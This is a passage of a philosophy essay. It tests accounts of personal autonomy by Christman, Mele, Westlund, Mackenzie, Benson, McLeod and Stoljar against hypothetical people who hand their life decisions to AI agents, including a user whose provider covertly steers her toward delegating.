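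For Christman, a desire can be the drifter's own because of how she would respond if she reflected on it, even if she never has. Few people have reviewed most of what they value, so a theory that required them to do so would leave hardly anyone autonomous. Christman also rejects the opposite view, close to Gerald Dworkin's in 1988, that having the capacity to reflect is enough. A second drifter might be just like the first, except that she would be appalled if she ever looked at what she had handed over. Both women have the capacity to reflect and have not used it, so Dworkin's account gives no reason to treat them differently. Christman would count only the one who would not mind as autonomous in delegating.

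The 1991 and 2009 versions can give different verdicts on a drifter. Suppose she loved planning meals five years ago, and would have turned off automatic purchases if she had seen where they would lead. She has since stopped caring about food, and would not mind if she learned the whole history today. Her wish to delegate is not autonomous under the 1991 conditions, because she would have resisted the change at the time, but it is autonomous under the 2009 conditions, because she is not alienated from it now. The later version lets her judge a gradual change by standards that the change itself may have produced. The earlier version avoids this, but it lets her past preferences decide whether her present ones are autonomous, even though people outgrow their interests all the time. Christman's piano example favours the later version. The case for the earlier one is stronger where the change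 came through someone else's settings and not through anything she did.

### The steered user

In version A, the steered user fails the 2009 test because she would disown her liking for delegation if she learned how her provider had cultivated it. Presumably she also fails the 1991 test, since she would have resisted if she had noticed it happening. Like the revolutionary, she fails even though nothing feels wrong to her. Frankfurt would treat the liking as hers until she found out, whereas Christman can say it was never hers.

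Whether she passes in Version B depends on why she would stay calm. If she would carry on because the agent does good work and she does not mind a little flattery, she passes. But her provider also made deciding for herself feel tiresome, and thinking through an awkward fact about her own life is a kind of deciding. If she dropped the subject after ten minutes because it felt like a chore, the steering would have distorted the reflection meant to test it. Christman's requirement of varied conditions suggests a way to tell. She could spend a month with an agent that never praised her, then consider the facts again. If she still did not mind, the acceptance would be her own.

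In an intermediate case, she might be angry with the company but still glad that she likes delegating, as Christman was angry with his piano teacher but glad that he came to like the piano. She would then fail the test in his 1991 account but pass the one in his 2009 account.

What the provider did would matter less if she had asked for it. A compulsive worrier might request the same programme of praise because she wants to become someone who lets things go. An argument in Christman's 1991 paper supports her. He writes that for any process supposed to subvert autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way, as an unconventional means of getting what she wants. The argument also supports the reviewer, who wants an AI agent to form most of her choices. But it applies only to people whose wish for the process is itself autonomous, so it does not cover the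 steered user in version A.

### The other delegators, and what the test applies to

The reviewer easily passes Christman's test, since she knows how she came to delegate and has reflected on it for weeks. The locked-in user has the same mind and history, so she passes too. Christman denies that autonomy requires the ability to do or want otherwise, because a devoted parent can be autonomous even if she could hardly stop being devoted. He has also argued against Marina Oshana's view that circumstances alone can take autonomy away.

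Christman's account also applies to the locked-in user's neighbour, who disliked AI agents until the bank required one and then grew fond of hers. Rodríguez Apólito discusses a similar case of Christman's, in which Abby, a keen runner, is paralysed in an accident, returns to an old interest in writing and makes a career of it. Christman counts this as autonomous adaptation. The neighbour may also have adapted autonomously, if she would still accept her fondness while remembering that the bank had left her no choice. If she would come to see it as a way of resigning herself to defeat, the fondness is not her own.

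The self-doubter's story leaves out how she came to distrust her judgement. Suppose that her father laughed at her opinions throughout her childhood. She fails Christman's test if she would repudiate her self-distrust on seeing this, and otherwise she passes. But there is something odd about letting her verdict on her own character decide the matter, because she gives her own verdicts no weight.

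The 2009 conditions also have a difficulty with scope, because they concern organizing values and delegating looks more like a means. Ruth wants to be solvent, see her friends and have her evenings free, and she uses an agent for these purposes as she might use a car. If those are her organizing values, the test applies to them, and she can pass it without any examination of how she came to like delegating. The 1991 version avoids this gap because it covers any desire, including the desire to delegate.

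Whether delegation organizes a life may depend on how much of life it covers. Someone who has handed over only her finances has adopted a method. For Ruth, delegation settles where she works, how doctors treat her and whom she sees, which is at least as much as obedience settles for a monk. It seems reasonable to call that an organizing commitment even if she never describes it as one. On this reading, the test can also apply to the drifter, because delegation structures most of her days even though she has no settled commitment to it.

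### Mele's alternative

Mele agrees that history matters, but he does not think a history is acceptable just because the person accepts it, or unacceptable just because she rejects it. Rodríguez Apólito explains Mele's argument with two people whose minds are exactly alike, one of whom got hers through brainwashing. Most people would say that only the person who was not brainwashed is autonomous, and since the two do not differ now, the difference must lie in their pasts. On Mele's view, a person has a value under compulsion if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her control over her mental life and, as a result, she cannot get rid of it or weaken it much. He makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, such as the worrier who asks for praise. He also requires that an autonomous person be a reliable deliberator whose beliefs allow her to deliberate in an informed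 way.

Mele should treat versions A and B alike, because the provider did the same thing in both. If the steered user's liking for delegation would fade after three weeks with a less flattering agent, she is not compelled to have it. If she tried making her own decisions for a year and found it as tiresome as ever, and if the praise bypassed her judgement, she is compelled. Her approval would not change this, because Mele holds that approval produced by manipulation cannot show that a person is autonomous.

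Rodríguez Apólito prefers Christman's approach because she thinks Mele comes close to replacing self-government with government by good reasons. Mele allows interventions that bypass a person's control if they make her a better deliberator. Under Mele's account, a provider that secretly trained Ruth to check her facts might then leave her autonomy intact, even if she would be furious to find out, whereas Christman's test takes that reaction into account.

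But the same feature makes his test easier to get round. A provider could make its users fond of delegating and unconcerned about why they were fond of it, which would turn version A into version B. Christman's only defence is the requirement that nothing distort the person's reflection. Quante makes a similar observation about someone who reflects and wrongly feels no alienation. If distorting factors explain her lack of alienation, the rule against distortion decides the case.

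### How much alienation is too much?

Quante's main objection is that "alienation" is ambiguous in the way Christman said "identification" was. In a mild sense, a person is alienated from a trait if she does not wholeheartedly affirm it. In a deep sense, she rejects it so violently that she can no longer present a settled sense of herself to other people. If mild alienation is enough to rule out autonomy, the test is as strict as one requiring wholehearted endorsement, and Ruth would fail it for being slightly embarrassed about her unanswered messages. If only deep alienation rules it out, nearly everyone passes. The steered user in version A would disown her liking for delegation, but she would still go to work the next day and could explain herself to her friends. She would therefore pass, as would the user in version B, and the test would no longer distinguish between them.

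Some of Christman's wording supports an intermediate reading. He describes an alienated person as feeling constrained by a trait and decidedly wanting to repudiate it, which is more than embarrassment but less than a breakdown. Version A seems to fit this description. Quante is right that Christman gives no criterion for drawing the line within this middle ground, but the test can still decide clear cases even if its boundary is vague.

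Quante also argues that rejecting a trait is itself an exercise of autonomy. If the steered user learns what her provider did, disowns the liking and cancels her subscription, she is governing herself about as well as anyone can. This seems true, but Christman's test is more useful before she finds out, because her ability to reject the liking does little for her while the provider keeps her from learning that there is something to reject.

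Quante proposes presuming that people are autonomous until someone gives a specific reason for doubt, instead of requiring them to meet a list of conditions. The drifter's acceptance of default settings is hardly such a reason, since most people keep most defaults. A provider's hidden attempt to cultivate its customers' desires is a better one. The proposal is close to how people ordinarily treat one another, and it puts the burden of proof on the critic of delegation. But it still needs a way to settle a doubt once someone has raised it. Quante's standard is whether the person can still critically evaluate herself, and by that standard versions A and B may again be equally autonomous.

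He also raises the problem of whose standards hypothetical reflection should follow. If it follows the person's own standards, whatever shaped her character has probably shaped them too. If it follows those of sensible people in general, the result no longer depends on who she is, though Christman looked at her life history because he thought it should.

### When the upbringing supplies the standards

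Critics of procedural accounts press the first half of this dilemma. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, reports Paul Benson's argument that women can internalise oppressive norms of femininity, and that a choice reflecting a norm of deference is not autonomous even when the woman herself supports it. The objection to Christman is that deference instilled by thorough socialisation would pass his test. A woman who learned as a girl that good wives defer will judge her upbringing by the standards it gave her, so she is likely to approve of it.

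Rodríguez Apólito develops the objection with another of Christman's examples. A woman enjoys playing the piano and does not remember that the man who taught her also abused her as a child. If she remembered, she would feel acutely alienated from the skill, so Christman says she is not autonomous with respect to it. Rodríguez Apólito points out that the test works here because the woman has since acquired values that condemn what the man did. If the abuser had been her father, and she had lived ever since in a society that gave fathers such power, she might not have felt alienated when she remembered.

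People may also have the feelings that Christman is looking for but misread them. Rodríguez Apólito draws on Jörg Schaub's claim that people attached to a social role tend to treat discomfort in it as their own failure. The norm-follower might feel uneasy when her agent picks a treatment for her knee without consulting her. Since she believes that responsible adults don't decide such things for themselves, she would take the unease as a sign that she is not yet responsible enough and try harder to delegate.

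Learning about other people's lives can change how a person feels about her own. Rodríguez Apólito imagines a woman who thinks of herself as shy and looks for the cause in her childhood, until she notices that most of her female colleagues also find it hard to speak up in meetings. She begins to suspect that her shyness is not just a matter of personality. The norm-follower might have a similar change of feeling if she moved to a town where people chose their own doctors. Christman can partly allow for this, since he wants the results of reflection to hold in a variety of conditions. He also counts an education that severely limits opportunities to raise questions as a distorting factor. This would cover an upbringing in a closed sect, but probably not the norm-follower's, because she lives among ordinary neighbours and can read about how other people live.

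Christman would ultimately accept that the norm-follower passes his test. Everyone's standards come from somewhere, and if outsiders could dismiss a person's considered values because of her upbringing, they could dismiss almost anyone's. He wants a theory that leaves traditional people free to speak for themselves. This is a strong reason not to overrule the norm-follower but a weaker reason to think she governs herself, because we can respect a person's choice without believing she had much chance to make a different one.

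The objection would be stronger for a child whose AI agent had chosen her clothes, hobbies and friends since she was four. Christman can ask whether she would be alienated from her wish to go on like this, but she has no earlier way of living from which to object. Mele's account does not obviously help either. He distinguishes ordinary upbringing from manipulation partly because young children do not yet have the powers of self-control that a manipulator would bypass. He adds that a non-dogmatic upbringing usually gives children the means to revise their values later, so he could at least ask whether the agent had given her those means.

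### Reflecting with the agent's help

An adult delegator may also rely on her agent when she considers whether to keep delegating. Christman did not discuss this, but his account of distortion can be extended to it. His examples of distortion are drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that keeps a person from considering other ideas, and restrictive education. He describes them as factors that guarantee a particular result.

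Suppose Ruth wants to know how she came to rely on her agent so much, and asks it to go through the records with her. It lists forty occasions on which it saved her money, and gives one line to the months when she lost touch with Dana. Outside help does not in itself distort her reflection. Christman wrote in 1991 that if a person needs therapy before she can consider her own motives, therapy is what makes her autonomy possible. An agent that reminded Ruth of things she had forgotten could likewise improve her reflection. But a selection of true facts can mislead her, and Christman's requirement that her history fit the accepted evidence would not rule out such a selection.

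If a distorting factor has to guarantee its result, Ruth's agent distorts her reflection only if she would end up content whatever the records contained. This test is too lenient, because an agent that slightly favoured contentment in every conversation for ten years could make a great difference without guaranteeing anything. Christman says the condition needs refining, because people systematically misjudge themselves even without outside influence. He mentions the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who tells himself he feels only a friend's concern for his cousin Sue, although he breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of her leaving.

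One possible refinement is to compare what Ruth would conclude after talking to her agent, after talking to her sister, and after a long walk alone. If she would be content only after talking to the agent, it has probably influenced her too much. If she would reach the same view each time, its help has done little harm. The comparison becomes difficult if Ruth no longer thinks anything through without an agent. The walk might merely confuse her, and it would be hard to know whether her confusion was a truer response than her contentment.

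### If the ability to reflect wears away

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, noticed that Christman's original conditions required rationality only in the reflection, actual or hypothetical, accompanying a desire's development. Read strictly, they would count a woman who chose delegation carefully at forty as autonomous in it at sixty, even if she could no longer think about it. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present. According to *Beyond History*, a paper on the ongoing aspects of autonomy, Mele's wider point is that a person must also be autonomous in continuing to have an attitude and in how it influences her behaviour.

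The 2009 conditions mostly accommodate this criticism, since they require present competence and a present capacity to reflect. Under them, if years of delegating left Ruth unable to consider whether she wanted to live this way, she would no longer be autonomous in delegating, however well she had chosen at the start. Studies of skill loss among AI users bear on how likely this is, but Ruth could forget how to draw up a budget and still be able to ask herself whether she likes her life. According to Walsh, Christman has said that a person reflects adequately if she can realistically imagine choosing otherwise. A delegator might lose that ability without noticing, because she doesn't need it in an ordinary week.

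Walsh makes this kind of continuing ability central. She defends a procedural account but drops the non-alienation condition. She thinks it relies too much on the person's own perspective and wrongly suggests that people lack autonomy wherever they are at odds with themselves. A mother with a demanding career may still run her own life even if she hates having to juggle the two. Walsh instead requires competence and what Andrea Westlund calls dialogical reflection, an ability to engage with points of view other than one's own. She applies both conditions at many moments, from when a person first makes a choice, through the years they keep to it, and into the future.

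In one of her examples, a student who enters nursing may have chosen it competently at eighteen, but relatives and a school counsellor had been directing her towards it since childhood, so the choice was less autonomous than it looked. Another student might drift into nursing without choosing it, and later come to understand the work and prefer it to the alternatives. The drifter's delegation to AI could become autonomous in the same way. For now it is only slightly autonomous, because she knows she could stop but has never connected that possibility with anything she cares about.

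On Walsh's view, the two versions of the steered user start out equally autonomous, since both chose without knowing what their provider was doing. If they found out, they would respond differently. The user in version B would choose to delegate again with better information, which would make her more autonomous in delegating than before.

Walsh thinks this account explains how people can defer autonomously. A nun may vow obedience, intend to keep her vows for life, and believe that breaking them would be wicked. Her deference is autonomous only if she continues to see that she could leave and her staying remains connected with her own aims. A wife whose every justification ends with what her husband thinks does not meet this standard, nor would a delegator who could explain her life only by citing what the agent recommended. Walsh follows Mill's argument that a person cannot freely sell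 herself into slavery, because she would be giving up all later use of her freedom. For Walsh, someone can choose to submit today and plan to submit forever, but she cannot make her later choices in advance, and her deference stops being autonomous if it turns into blind habit.

Walsh concedes that her account still depends partly on people's own assessment of their choices, which an oppressive upbringing may have affected, so it does not fully answer Benson. But it does make the reviewer's position less secure than Christman's conditions alone would suggest. The reviewer's weeks of thought made her original decision autonomous, but they do not guarantee that her delegating will still be autonomous in fifteen years. For that, she must remain able to think of a reason to stop, though she need not regularly overrule the agent, just as a contented wife need not keep threatening to leave.

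## Must the delegator see herself as fit to decide and to answer for her life?

The self-doubter passes Frankfurt's test and may pass Christman's, since neither requires her to have any particular opinion of herself. Several feminist philosophers, however, believe that a person governs her life only if she regards herself as fit to do so, or at least as someone who has to answer for how she lives. They were mostly writing about women whose husbands, doctors or communities had taught them that they counted for little, so the verdicts on AI delegators extend their views to cases they did not consider.

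### Self-worth and self-trust

Paul Benson's best-known example is named after the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband tricks his wife into doubting her sanity. Benson's 1994 version requires no trick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an excitable and imaginative woman is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician she trusts, takes this as a sign of hysteria and treats her as if she were crazy. She becomes helpless and disoriented, and loses her sense of her own worth.

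The woman can still reason as well as before, and she accepts the medical reasons for losing confidence in herself, so she does not resist the loss. She therefore seems to meet Christman's 1991 conditions. But Benson thinks she is no longer a free agent, because she has lost the sense that she is worthy to act. Having that sense involves "regarding oneself as being competent to answer for one's conduct" when other people make demands that one thinks they might appropriately make. The condition concerns only her view of herself, so she does not have to be competent in fact, and a hermit whom nobody regards as competent could still meet it.

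Some philosophers have tried to explain the case without adding a condition about self-worth. Allen, in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, defends a test much like Christman's. Someone who accepts it could say the wife would reject her self-distrust if she learned the diagnosis was bad medicine. But she might, like the self-doubter, give her own verdict no weight.

Trudy Govier argued in 1993 that people need self-trust because they cannot reflect on their lives without relying on their own judgement. She looked at victims of rape and incest, who often blame themselves and come to doubt their competence. Carolyn McLeod's 2002 account is more demanding. She describes Anna, who was in turmoil after a miscarriage at six weeks and felt unable to say what she was feeling. McLeod thinks this was partly because other people showed little sympathy for her grief. Women in Anna's position often hear that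 it could have been worse, which suggests there is nothing to grieve over.

McLeod defines self-trust as optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity, and holds that it must be justified. Someone who overestimates or underestimates her competence lacks the self-trust that autonomy requires. Two delegators could therefore feel equally sure of themselves but differ in autonomy. The reviewer trusts herself to notice when her agent has mismanaged the budget, and her trust is justified because she has kept her skills. If she had lost them without realising it, she would feel just as confident but would not meet McLeod's condition.

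### Authority that other people help to sustain

Catriona Mackenzie is interested in a person's standing to decide as well as her ability. Mackenzie (2019), in *Autonomía relacional, autoridad normativa y perfeccionismo*, a Spanish translation of a 2008 paper, describes normative authority as the authority to make the important decisions in one's life for one's own reasons. It is not enough that a decision expresses who the person is. She must also regard herself as a legitimate source of that authority, able and entitled to speak for herself. Mackenzie thinks this depends on self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem. The person sees herself as other people's moral equal, relies on her own convictions and feelings, and thinks her life worthwhile. (In later work, Mackenzie treats this kind of self-authorisation as one of three dimensions of autonomy.)

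Mackenzie compares two patients who want treatment to stop. Mrs B, who was paralysed from the neck down, asked a British hospital to switch off her ventilator. The hospital disputed her competence, and in 2002 she took it to the High Court and won. Mrs H has lost part of a leg to bone cancer. Her husband has left her because he is ashamed of her condition, and she tells her doctors that if the cancer spreads, she wants no more treatment.

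Mackenzie thinks that Mrs B is exercising her autonomy and that Mrs H's autonomy is under threat. Mrs H does not see herself as anyone's equal and cannot see the point of her life without her marriage. So Mackenzie argues that the doctors would not respect her autonomy by simply agreeing to her request, and that they should try to understand how things look to her, then help her recover some self-respect and find reasons to live. If the self-doubter's sister took the same approach, she would neither cancel the AI subscription nor accept "whatever it thinks best" as the last word. She might keep asking which friend the self-doubter would like to see on Saturday.

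According to Mackenzie, people can develop and keep these attitudes only if others recognise their authority. Even Mrs B, who had plenty of self-respect, needed a court to make the hospital treat the decision as hers. If Ruth's clinic writes to her agent about her knee, and her friends ask it when she is free, hardly anyone asks Ruth what she wants. On Mackenzie's view, this could gradually weaken her sense that her answer matters, even if the agent serves her well and nobody means any disrespect. It might help if the agent regularly asked for her opinion, but Mackenzie is writing about recognition between people, and it is unclear whether being consulted by a program would have the same effect.

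### Answering for one's commitments

Andrea Westlund's account requires an autonomous person to hold herself answerable "to external critical perspectives", but not to have any particular belief about her own worth. *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis* (Jackson 2018) quotes this condition, which Westlund proposed in 2003. She developed the idea in *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), and Benson commented on that paper in a symposium with *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* (2011).

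Westlund starts from Michael Bratman's proposal that a person's general policies about how to act can speak for her because they hold her life together over time. Ruth's policy of delegating seems to qualify, since it organises her work, her money and her weekends. Westlund objects that a depressed woman's exercise regime might organise her life just as thoroughly, and her friends could still say, "That's the depression speaking, not you!" She makes the same objection about deeply deferential people, whose only reasons for deferring are themselves deferential. Hill's wife, for example, takes every challenge as a question for her husband. If someone asked why she moved to a new city, she would say that he wanted to. If they asked why that settles it, she would say that he thinks wives should follow their husbands.

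In Westlund's main example, two fundamentalist women both accept a subordinate place in their families and communities. Only one is ready to listen to critics and respond to them, even if they never persuade her. Westlund thinks that only this woman is autonomous in her commitment. Natalie Stoljar, another commentator in the symposium, points out that their faith is equally central to who they are, so the difference between them cannot be that one is truer to herself. In her reply, Westlund accepts that a person may have autonomy or authenticity without the other.

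To be answerable in Westlund's sense, a person must feel that she owes a response to a legitimate challenge and be open to finding that she cannot defend some of her commitments. She does not have to win the argument or justify herself to everyone who asks, and her critics can even be imaginary. Stoljar asks what this implies about people whom nobody ever challenges. Westlund accepts that a woman who would answer, but has never had to, is autonomous in a way that a woman who would not answer isn't. This matters for the drifter, since nobody has asked her to explain why she leaves so much to her agent. Stoljar also doubts that people can develop the disposition to answer if they have had no education or open debate in which to practise it.

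Christman, who also took part, asked why the critics have to be people. He wrote that if answering objections is useful because it tests one's reasons, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions. AI agents can now do this, so Ruth's could ask her every Sunday evening why she still wants it to choose her contracts. Westlund replied that a deeply deferential person may be quite good at handling objections but doesn't hold herself to any expectation that she should. Ruth might likewise treat the Sunday questions as a puzzle to solve, and feel no obligation to answer when her sister asked the same thing.

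### Better judgement and no say

The reviewer and the self-doubter might both say that they leave things to the agent because it knows best, but they could mean very different things. The reviewer means that the agent judges better than she does. She can check this claim about reliability against her bank balance and her knee, and it may well be true. The self-doubter means that her say over her own life does not count. No record of good decisions could show that, because it is a claim about her standing, not her skill. A woman suing her employer may think her lawyer is a far better judge of a fair settlement and still think the lawyer may not settle without her.

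AI makes the two beliefs easier to confuse. A lawyer has no opinion about which friends her client should see, so the client still makes the other decisions in her life. Ruth's agent is good at most things. It may also predict what she will enjoy better than she can, so she cannot fall back on the usual division of labour, in which the expert knows the means and she knows what she wants. But predicting someone's choice well does not give the agent authority over it, just as a waiter who can always guess a regular customer's order still waits for her to give it.

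One way to tell the two beliefs apart is to look at how the delegator responds when she disagrees with the agent. Suppose it arranges for her to spend Saturday with a cousin, and she would rather see someone else. The reviewer may let the plan stand because she thinks the agent probably had a good reason, but she still regards her preference as a reason to change it. The self-doubter regards her preference only as a sign that she has failed to understand why the cousin is the better choice.

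Of the four accounts, only McLeod's makes it matter whether the agent really is better. If Ruth underrates herself, her self-trust is not justified. If the agent is better than she is, she can admit this and still trust herself, because she can be competent without being the best available judge. Mackenzie has no general objection to relying on someone else's judgement either. In one of her examples, a professor with a strong sense of authority in her work is comfortable letting her husband make all the family's financial decisions. But Mackenzie counts relying on one's own feelings as part of self-trust, so she might worry about a delegator who thought her agent knew better than she did whether she was happy.

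The self-doubter's belief that she has no say conflicts directly with the self-respect that Mackenzie requires, and with the moral worth that McLeod thinks an autonomous person must see in herself. It probably also conflicts with Benson's condition, since someone who gives her own judgement no weight is unlikely to feel competent to account for what she does. But she could still meet that condition if she thinks others can fairly demand only that she follow the agent's recommendations, and takes pride in following them well. Westlund observes that Hill's wife lacks self-worth in one sense but has it in another, because she is proud of her role.

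Westlund would not count a delegator's low opinion of herself against her autonomy. The delegator is autonomous if she can treat a challenge to that opinion as a question for her to answer and admits that she might be wrong, but not if she can only refer the question to the AI agent.

In another paper, *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund argues that a person can share authority over her choices with others without giving up her autonomy, by using what philosophers call normative powers, such as the power to give permission. If this extends to software, the reviewer uses her authority when she tells the agent to handle her invitations. The self-doubter gives the same instruction, but she does not think she had any authority to share.

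### Why did Ruth change jobs?

Suppose Ruth's agent ends her contract with a veterinary practice and accepts one with a freight company. When her friend Dana asks why she changed jobs, Ruth might reply in at least three ways.

Ruth might say, "I let the agent pick my contracts, because I used to take the first one that came along and then run out of money." Dana reminds her that she loved working at the vet's. "I did," says Ruth, "and I never told it how much I liked the people. If I still miss them in March, I'll have it look again." She doesn't know why the agent chose the freight company, but she answers for having let it choose. Westlund, Benson and Mackenzie should all count her as autonomous in delegating, because she treats the question as hers and feels able to deal with it. McLeod would agree if Ruth is right about how badly she used to choose and can tell by March whether she is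 unhappy.

Ruth might instead say the freight company pays nine per cent more and has better prospects. When Dana asks if Ruth cares about prospects, she looks at her phone and says they are important at her stage of life. When Dana asks if she will miss the people at the vet's, she looks at her phone again. Wieland, in *The Abnegated Self*, describes people who have lost contact with their own agency but can still give someone else's reasons for what they do. Wieland thinks people regularly give up parts of their agency in this way, for instance in hierarchical institutions.

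There is nothing wrong with getting one's reasons from someone else. A patient who repeats her doctor's explanation of a treatment may understand it and agree with it. Ruth could also have made the agent's reasons her own, for example by adding that the extra money would pay for a carer for her father. In this version she never adds anything, so Westlund would probably regard her as deeply deferential. Ruth does better on Benson's condition if she feels competent to answer for herself, as a fluent speaker with a phone might. McLeod could reply that this confidence is unjustified, because Ruth thinks she understands a decision when she can only recite the reasons for it. Mackenzie's verdict would depend on whether Ruth feels entitled to reject reasons she disagrees with.

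Finally, Ruth might say that she doesn't know. Dana asks if she is pleased, and Ruth says that work is fine and goes back to her soup. She may be thinking about the question for the first time, find it hard to talk about herself, or feel that it is none of Dana's business. Westlund's account allows for all of these, because people can show in different ways that they are answerable and do not owe everyone an answer. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, supports Westlund's approach to judging who is autonomous but warns that it can overvalue being articulate.

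But Ruth may also be silent because she cannot see why anyone would ask her about a decision the agent made, in which case she is not answerable in Westlund's sense. If she is silent because she thinks nothing she could say would be worth hearing, she resembles Benson's wife and lacks the authority Mackenzie describes. If people have brushed aside her feelings about work for years, she resembles McLeod's Anna. Dana cannot tell from one lunch which of these is true, but by asking she at least treats Ruth as someone whose answer counts.

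### Autonomy or responsibility?

Answerability may have more to do with responsibility than with autonomy. A similar worry applied to Benson's view before 1994, which was that free agents must be able to understand and apply the norms relevant to what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics think that accounts of this kind conflate autonomy with responsibility. They discuss Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, who grows up sharing the values of his father, a sadistic tyrant. JoJo's upbringing may excuse him from full moral responsibility, but it does not obviously follow that his actions are not his own. Benson revised his view partly to keep autonomy and responsibility separate.

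Westlund calls her condition "responsibility for self", and it concerns whether Ruth takes responsibility, not whether other people may assign it to her. Ruth could be responsible in the ordinary sense without meeting this condition. If her agent ended the contract with the vet's a week before the annual accounts were due, the vet could reasonably blame Ruth even if she thought she had nothing to answer for.

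Even so, a person can take responsibility for a decision she did not make. The head of a hospital may answer sincerely and well for a mistake by a nurse she has never met. The Ruth who promises to reconsider in March takes responsibility for working at the freight company, but she did not choose to work there. Westlund can reply that her condition applies to Ruth's commitment to delegating, and that Ruth's readiness to defend or revise this commitment shows that she isn't merely in its grip. This seems right, but it leaves the same gap between policy and results as the invitations from Dana did.

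Susienka argued in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that judges, doctors and citizens who hand high-stakes decisions to AI damage their own dignity, even if the AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts would. The argument draws on John Dewey's idea that people thrive partly by taking "effective responsibility" for their society, and lose their sense of responsibility when they feel that their contribution does not matter. Susienka fears that if AI systems worked out people's preferences from their data and acted on their behalf, people might stop seeing themselves as responsible, and the abilities they need for moral agency might decline. Susienka also thinks that someone who reports an AI's conclusion without endorsing it as her own has not taken responsibility for it. That would apply to the Ruth who keeps looking at her phone.

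Only part of this argument applies to private life. A judge owes a decision to the defendant, who deserves to have another human being consider what the sentence will do to his life. Ruth's choice of contract mainly affects Ruth, so a critic would have to say she owes it to herself to make the choice, much as Hill thought a servile person violates a duty to herself. The concern about declining abilities applies to her more directly, but it is a prediction. Susienka doubts that giving people the power to overrule an AI would be enough, since they would rarely use it. The reviewer does use that power, at least for now. The argument also concerns high-stakes decisions, so it supports taking back the choice of knee treatment more than the choice of electricity tariff.

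### Can Westlund remain neutral about values?

Westlund presents her account as content-neutral, but Benson doubts that it is. A woman who holds herself answerable applies to herself the standard that she should respond to certain criticisms, and people disagree about whether and when anyone should. She also needs some view about which challenges are legitimate, and she must think herself competent and worthy to answer before she can hold herself to answering. Benson therefore suspects that Westlund's account relies on the attitudes that his own openly requires. He regards his account as weakly substantive and does not see this as a problem, since the account can still count people as autonomous if they do not think of themselves as everyone's equals.

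Westlund answers that an autonomous person has to be answerable but need not believe in answerability. The norm-follower might say that nobody owes anyone an explanation of how she lives, yet still show that she is answerable by defending that opinion to Dana. Westlund compares this with Frankfurt's test, which requires people to endorse their desires but not the test itself. She also does not make answerability depend on a separate feeling of self-worth, because she thinks human psychology is too complicated for that, and suggests that holding oneself answerable is itself a form of self-respect. She agrees that a severe lack of confidence could destroy answerability, but thinks too much confidence could as well, since a person who is certain of her arguments has no real interest in objections.

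Westlund also concedes that formal accounts like hers may contain more values than philosophers have thought, and doubts that they differ sharply from weakly substantive ones. This concession seems reasonable and does little to weaken her account, which is still neutral about whether Ruth should delegate, though not about how Ruth should respond to someone who asks her why. It would be hard to say what answerability is without taking a position on that.

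### Are the conditions too easy to meet?

Stoljar's main objection is that people who have absorbed an oppressive norm can often defend it confidently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with one of Benson's own examples, an eighteen-year-old who does well in her studies and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and body. She may feel quite competent to explain herself by the fashion industry's standards because she thinks they properly apply to her. If so, she meets Benson's condition, although many people would say the industry governs this part of her life more than she does.

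James Rocha, the remaining commentator in the symposium, presses the point against Westlund. He finds it strange to say that a woman is in control of her life just because she can defend her values, if those values include the belief that she is worth less than other people. Westlund replies that oppression often does destroy answerability, perhaps more often than people like to think, but that when it doesn't, the woman can review what she got from her upbringing and so is not simply controlled by it.

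One argument for undemanding conditions is that telling someone her life is not her own can be insulting. Lee imagines Jane, a contented housewife who fails Stoljar's stricter test and would detest hearing that her preferences are a product of oppression. Lee thinks that anyone who doubts Jane's autonomy should at least ask for her reasons first, because outsiders easily misjudge what other people want and why. She accepts that a good answer can hide an oppressive influence, and recommends considering the circumstances in which a person gives it. Rocha would instead base respect on a person's capacity for autonomy, which nearly everyone has, so that we could call someone non-autonomous without treating her any worse.

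The norm-follower would answer Dana well, since she can confidently explain why she thinks responsible adults delegate. If she also listens to Dana's reply, she meets Westlund's condition as well as Benson's, and probably Mackenzie's. McLeod's condition gives little reason to fault her either, since she rates her judgement no lower than her neighbours' and may be right about that. If something is wrong with her autonomy, the problem has to do with the norm itself, as it does on Stoljar's own account.

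## Can a preference for delegating be non-autonomous because of the norm behind it?

The norm-follower respects herself and can defend her belief that responsible adults delegate. Natalie Stoljar's work gives a different reason to doubt that she governs her own life: the belief may be false, and she may be unable to see this.

### The feminist intuition

In 2000, Stoljar described the "feminist intuition" that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous". Her main example came from Kristin Luker's *Taking Chances*, which Lee (2022) discusses in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*. Luker studied women who had access to contraception and knew how to use it, but had sex without it, became pregnant and had abortions. Luker argued that they were not irrational, because they had weighed the costs and benefits of contraception and decided to take the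 risk.

Stoljar was interested in what the women saw as drawbacks and benefits. Some of them thought it unseemly for a woman to plan for sex. Others thought pregnancy made a woman worthier, or that she should prove her fertility to a man before he married her. So a woman might leave her pills at home because carrying them would show that she expected sex, and she might think her boyfriend would probably propose if she became pregnant.

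Stoljar argues that such women pass all the main procedural tests, and this one could too. She endorses her wish to seem modest, and it fits her other beliefs about sex and marriage, so her attitudes are coherent. She knows why she left the pills at home, so she does not lack self-knowledge. If she thought about how her mother had taught her these things, she would probably find nothing to resist, as Benson observed about upbringings of this kind. Nobody has hypnotised her or prevented her from thinking.

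Stoljar concludes that the tests leave out what she calls normative competence, which requires true beliefs as well as the ability to reflect critically on one's decisions. In her view, women who believe that motherhood makes them worthier lack this competence, because they "accept something false" and have absorbed the norm so thoroughly that they cannot see that it is false.

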